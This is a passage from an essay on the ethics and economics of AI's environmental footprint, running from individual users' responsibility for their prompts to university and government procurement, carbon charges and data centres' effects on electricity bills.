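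Users can opt out only of computation they start themselves. Luccioni herself complains of a "bait-and-switch", in which companies put generative AI into tools people already used. Ana Pinheiro Privette, a former sustainability official at Amazon's cloud business, goes further and says that without transparency people are not really choosing. That seems too strong for someone who types a question into a chatbot, since they could decide not to, but it fits a student who gets an AI summary with their search results without asking for it.

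Innes (2025), in *Academics should not feel guilty about AI use's environmental impact*, warned university staff against "green shifting", which moves responsibility for an environmental burden from corporations to consumers. He wanted staff to be aware of AI's impact without being blamed for it. Gilbert (2025), writing for Cambridge's Bennett School, would also rather companies disclosed the climate impact of developing their models than people worried about their own use. British universities now give students a similar message. The University of Kent's *AI and the Environment*, for example, tells students that it is unreasonable to place the burden on individuals, but encourages them to use AI mindfully. A guide from Jisc, the non-profit body where Innes works, and a sustainability association asks users to have a clear reason for using AI and to write prompts that avoid unnecessary output.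 The reassurance and the advice are consistent if "responsible" means blameworthy in the first and having a small duty in the second.

### Whether one person makes a difference

If a student's prompts make no difference to the climate, the student may not have even a small duty to cut them. Philosophers call this the inefficacy objection. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong gave it its best-known form in *It's Not My Fault* (2005), where he considers driving a fuel-inefficient car just for fun. He examines many moral principles and finds none that clearly forbids the drive, because global warming will be just as bad whether or not he takes it. He concludes that his duty is to get governments to act.

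The objection applies even more easily to a prompt than to a drive. Masley estimates in *What's the full "hidden" climate cost of a ChatGPT prompt?* that a prompt causes 0.27 grams of carbon dioxide emissions, including a share from training. A fifty-kilometre drive in a large car emits roughly 12 kilograms, about as much as 44,000 prompts.

The objection that one person's contribution makes no difference may apply too easily. By the same reasoning, nobody has a duty to skip a flight. Masley writes that a person could fly by private jet every day without noticeably affecting the climate, yet he still lists skipping a flight among worthwhile changes. He must think that small contributions matter when they are large enough to be worth avoiding. Chellappah, in *Collective Action & Climate Change*, rejects the objection partly because it could lead to apathy and defeatism. It could, but a discouraging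 argument can still be sound, so the objection needs a direct answer.

#### The expected effect of a prompt

In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan considers a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases don't affect the butcher's orders, but every 25th one triggers an order for another crate. A customer who doesn't know their place in the sequence therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the farm to supply 25 more chickens. The expected effect of buying a chicken is one more chicken supplied, the same as if the farm had raised it to order.

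A data centre company might order another rack of computers whenever its forecast rises by ten million prompts a day. One extra daily prompt would then have a one in ten million chance of triggering the order, and the rack would serve ten million prompts a day, so the expected effect of that prompt is one prompt's worth of hardware.

In *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism* (2019), Mark Budolfson argues that real supply chains contain slack. Shops throw food away, wholesalers hold stock, and producers respond to many things besides sales, so the chance that one purchase changes production may be far below 1 in 25, and the expected effect close to zero.

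This objection weakens the forecasting example. A company that starts a data centre today is planning for 2028 or later, and it will be thinking about agents, rival firms and the models it hopes to have by then. The number of people who ask for recipes this year may hardly affect its plans. While chips and grid connections are scarce, a user who abstains may also only free a machine for someone else, in which case the computers use just as much power.

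But forecasting can also magnify a user's effect. If planners see use doubling every year and extend the trend for three years, one extra daily prompt now becomes eight in the plan. Nobody outside the companies knows which tendency is stronger, so Kagan's answer of one prompt's worth is only a reasonable middle guess for construction.

Electricity supply has much less slack. A shop can keep a chicken in the freezer, but a grid has to match supply to demand from second to second, and batteries loosen that link only slightly. When a chip does more work, a power station somewhere soon generates more. In *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, Wickham (2026), a statistician and software developer, assumes that an idle chip draws about 30% of its full power and that the other 70% varies with use. If the machines run at three-quarters of capacity, roughly 64% of the average energy per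 token depends on how many tokens people request, and the rest keeps the machines switched on. Even if Budolfson is completely right about construction, the student's prompt still adds about two-thirds of the electricity use that the per-token average implies, except when the machines are already full.

Julia Nefsky raises a different problem in her replies to Kagan. His reasoning needs a point at which one more contribution makes someone worse off, and some harms may have no such point. A gram of carbon dioxide warms the world by too little for any thermometer to detect, and perhaps no particular gram turns a tolerable summer into an intolerable one. Each gram still adds its proportionate share of warming, but Nefsky asks why a share that makes nobody worse off should count morally.

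Her own answer, in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), is that an act can help bring about a result without changing whether it occurs, as long as the result is still open and might fail to come about partly because too few people act that way. Whether the student helps by abstaining would then depend on timing. Abstaining now can't help prevent the data centres due to open next year, because they are nearly finished, but those planned for 2032 are still open to influence. If hardly anyone is going to abstain, though, abstaining may have no real chance of reducing the number of data centres in 2032. Joining a campaign to make providers publish their energy use would more clearly count as helping, because the campaign has a better chance of success.

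#### Putting a price on the effect

If we accept something like Kagan's answer, we can estimate the expected harm. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide causes about 190 dollars of damage. At that rate, one prompt causes about 0.005 cents of damage. The student's twenty prompts a day emit about 2 kilograms of carbon dioxide a year, which causes less than 40 cents of damage.

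The essay *Universalizability Done Right* describes two mistakes people make with numbers like these. They round a small harm down to zero, or they judge it by the size of the total it belongs to. Masley's claim that the student's emissions "literally never matter" is an example of the first mistake, and telling the student that a biscuit recipe is part of a 600-megawatt-hour problem is an example of the second. A second version of the essay, Good Thoughts' *How to Think about Collective Impact*, recommends taxing carbon so that prices would include the harm and people could decide whether a purchase was worth the price. Without such a tax, they have to estimate the harm themselves.

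Most prompts are easy to judge, because almost anything useful is worth more than 0.005 cents of climate damage. A prompt that is useful to no one, such as the thank-you, is on this view very slightly wrong. The 190-dollar figure covers only climate damage, though, and the water a prompt evaporates may matter a great deal in one town and not at all in another. Some people also reject the idea that a benefit to the student can outweigh a harm to someone who was never asked. That objection is more serious when the harm falls on people living beside a data centre than when it comes from one user's 2 kilograms of emissions.

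### Complicity

Some arguments against using AI don't depend on its effects. De Fine Licht's *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education* separates arguments about making a difference from arguments about taking part in a harmful system, and looks at how both apply to AI's energy use. Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) gives the fullest defence of the second kind.

Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would have burned even if any one crew had stayed at home, so each airman could truthfully say that he had made no difference. Kutz still thinks each was accountable, because each intentionally did his part in their joint attack. On his view, taking part intentionally makes a person complicit, whether or not their contribution was necessary.

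Kutz's idea fits chatbot users badly. The airmen knew the plan and intended to carry it out, while the student intends to finish an essay and probably has no view on data centres. Kutz recognises that pollution differs because drivers have no common project, and he offers a weaker kind of accountability for people whose shared way of life causes harm. On that weaker basis, the student should care about the result and be ready to help change it, which is close to Young's position. The student who receives an unrequested AI summary hasn't chosen to take part, and I find nothing in Kutz's idea that would make them complicit.

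Complicity is a more plausible charge against a customer who knows what a provider is doing and keeps paying for it. Subscriptions matter more than single prompts, because a company can show them to investors as evidence of demand for more data centres. Someone who renews after learning that the provider is draining a dry region's aquifer is helping to fund the draining, regardless of how much one subscription adds to the company's demand forecast. But a person can be complicit only in a wrong, and running a data centre on clean power in a rainy region may not be wrong.

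### Three kinds of user

The student's habits are a poor guide to what other people use. The table compares twenty text prompts a day with two heavier kinds of use. Its figures for energy per task come from Google and Bahi, and its carbon figures are based on the American average of 0.348 kilograms per kWh that Wickham uses. It excludes training and chip manufacturing.

| User | Assumed use | Electricity a year | Range | Carbon dioxide a year |
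|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student who chats | 20 text prompts a day | 1.75 kWh | 1.2–7.2 kWh | 0.6 kg |
| Maker of videos | Ten short clips a week | 64 kWh | 2–490 kWh | 22 kg |
| Programmer with agents, from Bahi's figures | 230 working days | 495 kWh | 280–1,360 kWh | 170 kg |
| Wickham | About 11,000 dollars' worth of tokens | 2,200 kWh | 1,600–2,200 kWh | 780 kg |

The rows for heavy use are based on outside estimates, and Wickham is unusually open about how he made his. He takes a server with eight AI chips that runs Kimi K3, an openly available model, and adds the power for its other parts, cooling and time spent below full capacity. He estimates that the server draws 17.5 kilowatts and processes 93 billion tokens a month, which works out to about 0.14 kWh per million tokens.

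Most of his work went through closed models, for which he has no such data. He assumes that a model that costs ten times as much per token also uses ten times as much energy, though he admits that companies may not set their prices so rationally. We can test this assumption by applying the Kimi figure to all of the roughly 6 billion tokens his agents processed in 6.3 months. That gives 840 kWh (1,600 kWh over a year) instead of the 1,200 kWh he reports. About 98% of those tokens were text that an agent was rereading, so the energy used for rereading is a bigger uncertainty than the prices.

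Even the lower figure is about 900 times the student's. By Wickham's own estimate, his agents emit nearly twice as much in a year as Masley says Bob saves by going vegan, and about as much as one and a half of the 45 flights Wickham took in the past twelve months. If Masley is right to recommend skipping a flight, then heavy agent use is also worth thinking about, and his reassurance should apply only to chatbots. Ten million programmers working like the one in Bahi's figures would use about 5 TWh a year, more than twenty times as much as the 2.5 billion daily prompts in Innes's calculation.

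That doesn't show that Wickham should stop. At 190 dollars a tonne, his 780 kilograms do about 150 dollars' worth of climate damage, little more than 1% of what he pays for the tokens. If the work is worth 11,000 dollars to him, it is very probably worth 11,150. But a person in his position, far more than the student, has a duty to find out roughly what the habit consumes, to avoid running agents on jobs that don't need them, and perhaps to pay for the damage. He also has more ways to reduce the total, since he chooses the model, how many agents run at once and how long they run. Many programmers have an employer who makes these choices for them.

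Video makers are the hardest to judge. By Bahi's reference values, one short clip uses as much electricity as about 365 short chat answers, though his estimates for a clip vary widely. Madani compares a complex video to running an efficient light bulb for 42 hours and a text reply to running it for two and a half minutes, a ratio of about a thousand. Innes asks whether people should feel guilty about an AI video of their dog dancing. At 124 Wh on an average American grid, the clip causes slightly less than one cent of climate damage, so guilt seems excessive. Someone who generates fifty versions to pick the funniest causes about 40 cents of damage, as much as the student does in a year.

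These differences also show which advice to users is worth giving. The Institute for Research Software's *Hidden Figures, Hidden Costs*, from November 2026, recommends using small models for small tasks, starting a new thread when the old one is no longer needed, generating fewer images and videos, and switching off web search and extended reasoning unless the task calls for them. A long thread wastes energy because the model processes the whole conversation again with every message. Switching off reasoning for a simple question saves about 4 Wh, more than 250 times what the student saves by not saying thank you. Madani's advice to leave out politeness is harmless, but someone who makes a video a day would save far more energy by making fewer videos.

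### Whether seeing the footprint changes what people do

Many researchers hope people would use AI more sparingly if they could see what it consumes. Shaolei Ren, who studies AI's water use, told Dazed he hoped that, given figures for water, energy and health effects, some people might stop using AI to plan their day and keep it for more meaningful purposes.

General awareness of AI's footprint seems to do little to limit use. Times Higher Education's *Environmental researchers know the impact of AI* (2026) describes academics who use AI more and more in their research although they know about its footprint. They might have used it even more without that knowledge, and they may have judged correctly that their research was worth the electricity.

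A specific figure might do better than general awareness. Dan Cohen, a historian who writes the newsletter *Humane Ingenuity*, points out that people know a bicycle is better for the planet than a petrol car but have no such intuition about AI models. When he gives Claude a basic task, he can't tell whether he is using a much larger model than the task needs. A figure displayed beside the answer could help, but only if the display also showed what a smaller model would have used.

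The best evidence comes from large trials on household electricity. Hunt Allcott's *Social Norms and Energy Conservation* (2011) found that letters comparing American households' electricity use with their neighbours' cut it by an average of 2% across about 600,000 households. Carbon labels on canteen meals have also had effects of a few per cent. If a display cut AI electricity use by 2%, the student would save 35 Wh a year, enough to run a 10-watt lamp for three and a half hours, and Wickham would save about 44 kWh. These estimates may be too high, because households save money by using less electricity, while the student's university pays a flat fee and the student pays nothing.

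Showing people consumption figures can also lead them to consume more. In a Californian trial that Wesley Schultz and colleagues reported in 2007, households that learned they used less electricity than their neighbours went on to use more, unless the message included a smiling face to show approval. Chatbot users could easily react in the same way. Masley says that the popular claim of a bottle of water per prompt is far too high and that even the researcher behind it no longer accepts it. Someone who had believed it and then saw Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres on the screen would have good reason to stop worrying and might well ask more questions. That would be sensible for text prompts, but it could add much more to consumption if the same person assumed that agents and videos used just as little.

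Wickham calculated that his agents consume about 5,700 litres of water a year and compared this with his garden sprinklers, which use around 240,000. He had followed his landscapers' watering suggestion without much thought, and he now feels he should change it.

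## The responsibility of universities, employers and public bodies that buy AI

Wickham chose his own agents and pays for them himself. People who use AI at work or at university have usually chosen much less. In January 2025 the chief procurement officer of California State University signed a 17-million-dollar contract with OpenAI for the whole institution. DeHoyos (2026), in *A dirty secret in disguise*, a column in a student newspaper, complains that the faculty never consented. The roll-out covered more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff, according to Rowsell (2026), in *Is universities’ AI embrace undermining their net-zero targets?*

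An organisation that buys AI has more control over the product's environmental footprint than a user does, but less than the provider. It picks the supplier, decides who gets an account, and can require people to use the product. It can ask for environmental data before it signs, and some contracts let it choose the default model or switch features off. But it does not design the model or choose the data centre's site.

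### Three buyers

Suppose everyone covered by California State's contract sends twenty text prompts a day, at the 0.24 Wh per prompt that Google measured. They would use about 0.9 GWh a year and cause about 320 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions on an average American grid, roughly as much as 600 of Wickham's flights, which is little for half a million people. If one in fifty of them also used coding agents as heavily as the programmer in Bahi's figures, those 10,000 or so people would add 5.2 GWh a year, more than five times as much as everybody's chat. So which features the university pays for, and for whom, probably matters more than whether it buys a chatbot.

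A university knows little more than its students about how much energy each prompt uses, but it is in a better position to ask the supplier. A university that signed a contract without asking has a weaker excuse than one that asked and got no answer. Rowsell's magazine, Times Higher Education, asked seven universities how they track emissions from AI, and only Surrey, Manchester and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology responded.

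Universities, unlike students, can also run their own AI systems. LAist's *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) reports that the University of California and the state's community colleges are discussing an expansion of their own systems, to save money and avoid data-security risks. Universities could measure the electricity use of such systems directly. However, these systems might use more electricity per answer than cloud services, because a server draws power even when it is idle. The University of Maryland tells its staff and students that cloud systems are often more efficient than ageing campus machines. A system shared by many universities would be more likely to stay busy.

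A firm that runs agents continuously has more control than a university with a chatbot licence. Suppose it runs 50 coding agents day and night, each finishing two tasks an hour. At Bahi's 150 Wh per task, they would use about 131,000 kWh a year, as much as 75,000 people who each send twenty text prompts a day. His range for a task gives a total between 53,000 and 254,000 kWh. Nobody types these requests, so the firm is itself the user and cannot pass the duty to an individual. It can also see from its bills how many tokens it buys, though not how much energy they take.

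Computer Weekly's opinion piece *The digital diet and the growing cost of AI energy use* (2026) calls such firms "orchestrators" and wants their IT departments to audit the AI they run and move tasks to smaller, task-specific models. It puts the energy saving at 90%, but the UNESCO figure in Lipstein's *Greening AI in the Public Sector* (2026) is "up to 90%", so a firm should expect less. A firm that moved half its tasks and halved the energy used for each would still save about 33,000 kWh a year.

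A government department that wants a chatbot to answer questions about building permits can make environmental disclosure a condition of its tender. Lipstein, whose handbook for public buyers draws on ten months of fieldwork, observes that buyers can influence a product's footprint more when they can customise it, while off-the-shelf products are easier to compare. But a lot of AI reaches departments without a tender, through free pilots, small purchases or features that a supplier adds to software they already have. Like the student with the unrequested summary, a department may get a feature it never ordered, but it employs people to read contracts and can object at renewal. Unlike a private firm's customers, residents cannot go to a rival for their permits, which gives the department another reason to take care.

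### When people have to use AI

Blame requires control, so someone whose institution compels them to use AI is less to blame for its footprint than someone who chooses to use it. Michael Draper, a professor of legal education at Swansea, described to Rowsell a case in which a lecturer designs an assessment that requires AI and some students object on environmental grounds. Students who comply still contribute to the footprint, but most of the duty to justify and limit it moves to the institution.

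The lecturer's choice of task can affect energy use far more than anything the students do. If 300 students each have to make one short video, they use about 37 kWh at Bahi's reference value, as much as one student sending twenty prompts a day would use in 21 years. If each student sent twenty text prompts instead, the class would use 1.4 kWh. Students are still responsible for use beyond what the task requires, such as making thirty videos when they only need one.

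Institutions can also compel AI use to different degrees. A campus licence does not force anyone to use AI, but a course that builds it into every assignment nearly does. Sarah Hartley, Emily Robinson and Mayra Rodriguez of the University of Exeter report in Times Higher Education that environmental researchers who kept using AI despite knowing its footprint most often held universities and funders responsible, citing servers they had not chosen and the pressure to publish. Others pointed to colleagues with larger models, but rarely said what counted as larger. The argument about publishing pressure is partly sound, because universities decide whom to promote and for what. Colleagues' heavier use is a poor excuse, because it does not reduce the footprint of one's own.

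An institution may have a good reason to require AI use. Jonatan Pinkse, a business scholar at King's College London, told Rowsell that universities face demands for AI-literate graduates. That would justify teaching the skill with the adequate tool that has the smallest footprint, but not rejecting every student's objection. Times Higher Education's *Universities ‘should demand emissions data’ from AI firms* (2026) reports that the University of Wales Trinity Saint David set up an ethics group after students raised environmental and other concerns. The group is considering how staff should respond to students who refuse to use AI and whether assessments should ever require it. An alternative assignment worth the same marks would give those students a choice.

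### What institutions are asked to do

The report that Aczel and colleagues wrote for UNU-INWEH (2026), the United Nations University's water and environment institute, divides the work among eight groups.

| Group | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| Developers and providers | Build efficient models, publish comparable footprints, make low-energy settings the default |
| Governments and regulators | Require disclosure, plan for AI's energy demand, favour low-footprint tools when buying |
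| International and standards bodies | Agree on methods of measurement |
| Researchers and universities | Develop open tests of energy use, train people to build and regulate AI |
| Civil society and media | Track disclosures and explain footprints to the public |
| Users and enterprises | Choose low-energy options, set energy or token budgets, default to smaller models, buy on environmental criteria |
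| Investors | Examine footprints before they finance anything |
| Local communities | Take part early in decisions about sites and share the benefits |

A weakness of this division is that it treats universities as places that study AI and puts buyers' duties under "users and enterprises". A university that signs a contract for half a million people is therefore in the same group as a student asking a question. The report also concedes that institutions lack the information to make environmentally informed choices, so buyers cannot meet some of their duties until developers meet theirs.

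Hartley, Robinson and Rodriguez are more specific about universities, which they say should measure AI's footprint and show it to researchers, make low-impact options the default, bring the subject into research ethics, funding and promotion rules, and give one cross-university group the authority to act. They recommend the group because IT, purchasing and sustainability offices can each assume that another office is responsible.

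#### Measuring use

Institutions have begun to measure their use of AI and its effects, but they have little to report so far. Oxford's gardens, libraries and museums are piloting a tool that measures their staff's use of generative AI. Manchester is giving Microsoft's Copilot to all staff and students, and told Rowsell that it was still exploring how to monitor the effects. It is modelling them with Microsoft, which gives it access to the supplier's knowledge, but outsiders may reasonably want to see the method because Microsoft is helping to assess its own product.

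Measuring AI use is more useful when the institution also sets a limit. The UNU-INWEH report recommends budgets in tokens, computing hours or kilowatt-hours, with targets that allow for growth. A university needs a budget for total use to see whether a rebound in use has cancelled its savings per answer. Token counts are a poor way to compare different models, but they are good enough for tracking one model over time.

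#### Choosing the defaults

Default settings affect even people who never read the guidance. As an illustration, the UNU-INWEH report calculates that a concise mode would save 87 to 98 GWh a year across ChatGPT if it cut the tokens in common exchanges by 30% and the energy by 25%. Halving both the width and the height of a generated video cuts the energy to about a sixteenth. A clip that takes 124 Wh would then take about 8 Wh, and the difference would power the student's daily prompts for more than three weeks.

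Buyers control only some of these settings. Staff who find the default model too weak may also open private accounts with larger models, where the institution can neither count nor limit their use. A low-energy default that staff can easily switch to a larger model is therefore probably safer than a ban on larger models. Hartley and her colleagues also propose that universities stop accepting AI additions as the default in the software they provide, which would prevent unrequested summaries across a whole campus.

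#### Writing disclosure into contracts

Buyers have the most influence before they sign a contract. Lipstein reports that public and private customers find the major AI developers slow to respond once the contract is in place, and that switching suppliers then becomes difficult. She wants buyers to ask whether the task needs AI at all before they approach any supplier.

For tenders, she reproduces a scorecard from the British government's purchasing agency. A bidder gets 0 points for offering only company-wide practices, 33 for a general plan with targets, 66 for a measured baseline of the product's own carbon impact, and 100 for estimates that fit the buyer's equipment and evidence of past reductions. A provider that answered only with its annual renewable-energy matching would score nothing, which seems right. However, the effect depends on how much weight the buyer gives the environment.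 If it counts for 10% of the marks, a bidder who scores 0 instead of 66 loses 6.6 points out of 100, which a somewhat lower price can offset. UCISA's *Sustainable Procurement in Higher Education* notes that purchasing decisions have often put upfront cost, functionality and speed of delivery first.

Lipstein also gives a model contract clause from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. It requires the supplier to provide an AI Energy Score or equivalent figures, and lets the buyer treat missing figures as a breach and impose penalties. The supplier only has to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to improve efficiency, so in practice the buyer can enforce only the disclosure.

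### Emissions that suppliers do not report

In 2021 Universities UK, which represents British universities, committed them all to setting targets for Scope 3 emissions or starting to develop them. Scope 3 includes the services they buy, and the University of Edinburgh's *The Sustainable Supply Chain Pathway* (2025) puts the supply chain at 55% to 65% of the university's emissions. But the guide that Innes wrote with Charlotte Bonner, head of the Environmental Association for Universities and Colleges (EAUC), states that most AI vendors provide no energy figures per query or per user. Universities that buy from these vendors therefore cannot report those figures.

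A university can still publish how many people use which tools and give a rough range for the energy used, as in the California State calculation, which needs only a head count and published energy figures. De Vries-Gao expects universities at least to mention AI in their sustainability statements, and told Rowsell, "if you're not discussing it, you're probably not thinking about it". The objection therefore justifies publishing imprecise figures, but not leaving AI out. It is strongest when a university has to choose between two suppliers, because a rough range for AI in general does not show which of them uses less energy.

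The University of Surrey now requires carbon data from suppliers under its purchasing policy and has begun to collect it, including from AI vendors. How useful the rule is will depend on whether vendors supply figures for the university's own use of their services or only company-wide totals.

### How much leverage a buyer has

The University of California's new agreement with OpenAI, announced in November 2026, covers all students and faculty. It costs 1.2 million dollars a year, according to Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the university went ahead despite faculty concerns. The university has around 300,000 students, so it pays about four dollars a year for each, and losing the contract would barely affect OpenAI's revenue.

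But a price that low suggests that OpenAI wants something besides the fee, probably students who will keep using its products after they graduate. Bonner similarly says that suppliers have "a big marketing interest in the student base". She thinks universities have more power than they suppose if they act together, ideally with other sectors such as health. EAUC's *A practical guide to AI and environmental sustainability in post-16 education* (2026) calls for joint requests to suppliers for energy, water and carbon data. In October 2026, British education bodies published a joint statement urging AI companies to be more open about costs and governance, according to Times Higher Education's *Universities push for AI firms to be more transparent on costs* (2026).

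Buyers who question AI suppliers jointly are not guaranteed useful answers. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, has suppliers complete a FactSheet of 23 open questions about their products' design, data and performance. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets. Twenty-two received the lowest mark on training data. Twenty-one gave no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure without giving a number. Suppliers did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 FactSheets getting full marks on that question. Some suppliers told the researchers that they saw the FactSheet, which the coalition publishes, as a chance to attract customers.

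Energy figures may fare no better if suppliers can omit them without penalty. Lipstein is more hopeful, because suppliers have reported that growing demand for sustainability information led them to measure their performance. Both findings can be true, since suppliers with good figures gain by publishing them, while those with bad figures gain by being vague. A buyer can remove the advantage of vagueness by scoring vague answers as zero. But penalties could also make suppliers more guarded. One official told Kuehnert and colleagues that a vendor had answered as well as it could because it "felt safe in the relationship". Buyers might learn more if suppliers disclosed information confidentially, but the public and other buyers would remain uninformed.

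Refusing to buy AI is a riskier threat for the buyer. Pinkse thinks a university that declared itself free of AI would lose students to its competitors, and that it would be unfair to demand this of universities. He is probably right, but competition explains only why a university buys AI, not why it would do so without asking about energy use, since asking would hardly put off applicants.

### Guidance that passes the duty on

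Much institutional guidance is advice to individuals. Loughborough University's *Be Environmentally Responsible* tells users to consider whether AI is necessary and to select the model that best fits the task. The University of Warwick asks people to save reasoning modes for work that needs them and to use image and video tools only when text won't do. This is sensible advice, and Warwick's concentrates on the heavy uses. But Loughborough's advice on selecting a model helps only people who have several to choose from, and on a campus licence the university largely decides which models are available.

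An institution can also shift responsibility onto its own members, perhaps without noticing, as the University of Maryland's guidance seems to do. Its list for universities includes carbon assessments, research strategy, grant applications and workshops, but not purchasing. Its list for individuals includes choosing greener providers and asking AI companies to disclose their energy and water use. A procurement office could do both with far more effect. Innes told Rowsell that the green shifting he warns against draws attention away from institutions, "where we have the greatest leverage".

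The University of British Columbia advises individuals, but it also asks suppliers of learning technology to disclose their environmental practices and says it will prioritise those with strong renewable-energy commitments. This makes the people who sign the contracts responsible for assessing suppliers. Like market-based emissions figures, the criterion could favour a company that buys renewable-energy certificates over one on a cleaner grid.

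## Who should pay for power, water and pollution

When a university pays for an AI service, the supplier spends part of the fee on chips, electricity and water. Some of the service's burden falls on people outside that contract. Its carbon dioxide emissions warm the climate for everyone, and a new data centre can raise the electricity bill of a household that has never used a chatbot.

Under the polluter pays principle, which David Miller defends, those who cause pollution should pay to prevent or repair it. In 1972 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted an economic version, in which polluters pay for the pollution controls governments require and their prices reflect the cost. Under this version, an AI company can raise its prices to cover a pollution charge without violating the principle, because its customers are buying the service that causes the pollution.

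### Who pays first and who bears the cost

The party that hands over the money is not always the one that ends up poorer. A provider that has to pay a pollution charge can accept a lower profit, raise its subscription price, show more advertisements to people who use the free version, or offer them less. Economists call the final division of a charge its incidence. In a competitive market it depends on how readily each side changes its behaviour:

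buyers' share of a charge = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

An elasticity is the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. If a 1% price rise leads customers to use 1% less AI and suppliers to offer 3% more, customers bear 3 ÷ (1 + 3), or three quarters, of a charge. A one-dollar charge then costs customers 75 cents and suppliers 25 cents, and the split is eventually the same whichever of them sends the dollar to the government.

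The market for AI fits this formula only loosely, since a few firms dominate it and many users pay nothing. A university with a fixed-price contract pays no more until it renews. A charge on only one company is harder to pass on to customers, because they can move to a rival. Companies publish too little about their costs for outsiders to measure how much they pass on.

If customers bear the cost, users share responsibility by paying in proportion to their use. If shareholders bear it, the companies pay. Either result is compatible with the polluter pays principle. Charging people whose only connection with AI is that they use the same electricity grid violates it.

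### A charge of 100 dollars a tonne

Google's 2025 paper put the median Gemini text prompt at 0.03 grams of CO₂ equivalent. At $100 a tonne, the charge on that prompt would be $0.000003. The table applies the same rate to larger amounts, using figures from earlier sections where they exist.

| What the charge covers | Emissions | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| One median Gemini text prompt | 0.03 g | $0.000003 |
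| Twenty text prompts a day for a year, on an average American grid | 0.6 kg | 6 cents |
| A programmer's year with coding agents | 170 kg | $17 |
| A 100-megawatt data centre running all year on gas power | 350,000 tonnes | $35 million |
| A company that emits ten million tonnes | 10 million tonnes | $1 billion |

A charge of three ten-thousandths of a cent per prompt would not lead anyone to change a question. Raising a billion dollars would take 333 trillion such prompts, or about 365 years at ChatGPT's 2.5 billion a day. A company that emits ten million tonnes does so mainly through other activities, such as buying servers, constructing buildings and running heavier services.

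The same rate also affects the choice of where to build. If the 100-megawatt data centre moved from gas power, at 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, to a hydropower grid at 0.05, its yearly charge would fall from 35 million dollars to about 4.4 million, a saving of about 30 million dollars a year.

How the government defines the charge also matters. A charge per tonne of emissions would give the company a reason to switch from gas to hydropower, whereas a flat fee on every prompt would be the same with either source.

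Governments would also have to charge for each tonne of emissions only once, since the utility, the data-centre operator and the university can all list the same tonne in their accounts. The simplest approach is to charge the power station, as the European Union's emissions trading system does. The station's owner then raises the price of electricity, and the data-centre operator pays more whether or not it holds renewable energy certificates from a distant wind farm.

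A charge of this size would probably change how companies power AI more than how much AI they run. Even if Wickham's suppliers passed on the whole charge, he would pay only 0.7% more for his tokens. Alphabet would owe $1.9 billion on its 2025 emissions, less than 1% of what it may spend on capital projects in 2026.

### How a data centre changes its neighbours' bills

Suppose a utility has yearly costs of 100 million dollars and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, so it charges 10 cents for each. A new data centre then uses another 250 million kilowatt-hours a year. If the utility has spare capacity and serving the data centre adds only 15 million dollars to its yearly costs, the average price falls to 9.2 cents. If it has to build a power station and lines costing 40 million a year, the average rises to 11.2 cents. A household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year saves 80 dollars in the first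 case and pays 120 more in the second. Existing customers' bills rise only if each new kilowatt-hour costs more than the old average.

Until recently, data centres seem to have mostly lowered household electricity rates. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that a 10% increase in a state's data-centre capacity lowered these rates by about 0.4%. Between 2019 and 2024 the average customer lived in a state where capacity grew by 160%, which they estimate left rates 6% lower than they would otherwise have been.

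A simple comparison of states would not show how data centres affect electricity prices, because companies may build where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore used the length of the interstate highways planned for each state in 1947. Highways predict where data centres go, presumably because fibre-optic cables run beside them. The method assumes that, after adjusting for income and population, highways affect electricity prices only through data centres. That is open to doubt, since highways also attract factories. The statistical link between highways and data centres is also fairly weak, though a test designed for weak links still rules out a price increase. Two of the study's three economists work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which the power industry funds.

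Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory similarly found that real electricity prices fell between 2019 and 2024 in the states where demand grew most, according to the American Public Power Association. The consultancy E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) notes that this pattern does not hold in the region of PJM, the grid operator for all or part of thirteen eastern states and Washington, DC. It also cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average price increase in some counties after their first data centre opened. Other causes of rising bills, including inflation, volatile gas prices and spending on grid upgrades, make it hard to isolate the effect of data centres.

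#### The price of capacity in PJM

Watten and colleagues warn that limits on new supply could reverse their result, and their data end in 2024. PJM reached such limits soon afterwards. It holds auctions in which power stations offer to be available at peak times, and every electricity supplier in the region shares the cost. When forecast demand rises and few new stations bid, the price rises, and existing stations receive the higher price too.

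The price of one megawatt of capacity for one day rose from $28.92 for the year beginning in June 2024 to $269.92 a year later, and has been above $320 in all three auctions since, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). Temporary price caps stopped it from going higher. For a home that draws 3 kilowatts at the peak, the yearly cost would rise from about $32 to about $356 if its supplier passes on the whole cost.

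Joseph Bowring, whose firm independently monitors the market, told Utility Dive that data centres caused 6.3 billion of the 16.4 billion dollars in charges from the latest auction, and 29.4 billion of the 63.6 billion from the last four. These sums include what data centres pay for their own capacity, so other customers do not bear all of it. Through the capacity market alone, existing and forecast data centres accounted for 9% of PJM's wholesale price in the first seven months of 2026, or about one cent per kilowatt-hour (Utility Dive, 2026).

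Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, mainly blame PJM. They rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimate that errors in it cost residents 12 billion dollars between 2025 and 2027. Their firm sells its own energy model, which is a reason for some caution. Bowring compares the actual auction with one that had no data centres, while Boswall and colleagues compare it with one that had a better model. The two explanations are compatible because either change could have lowered bills.

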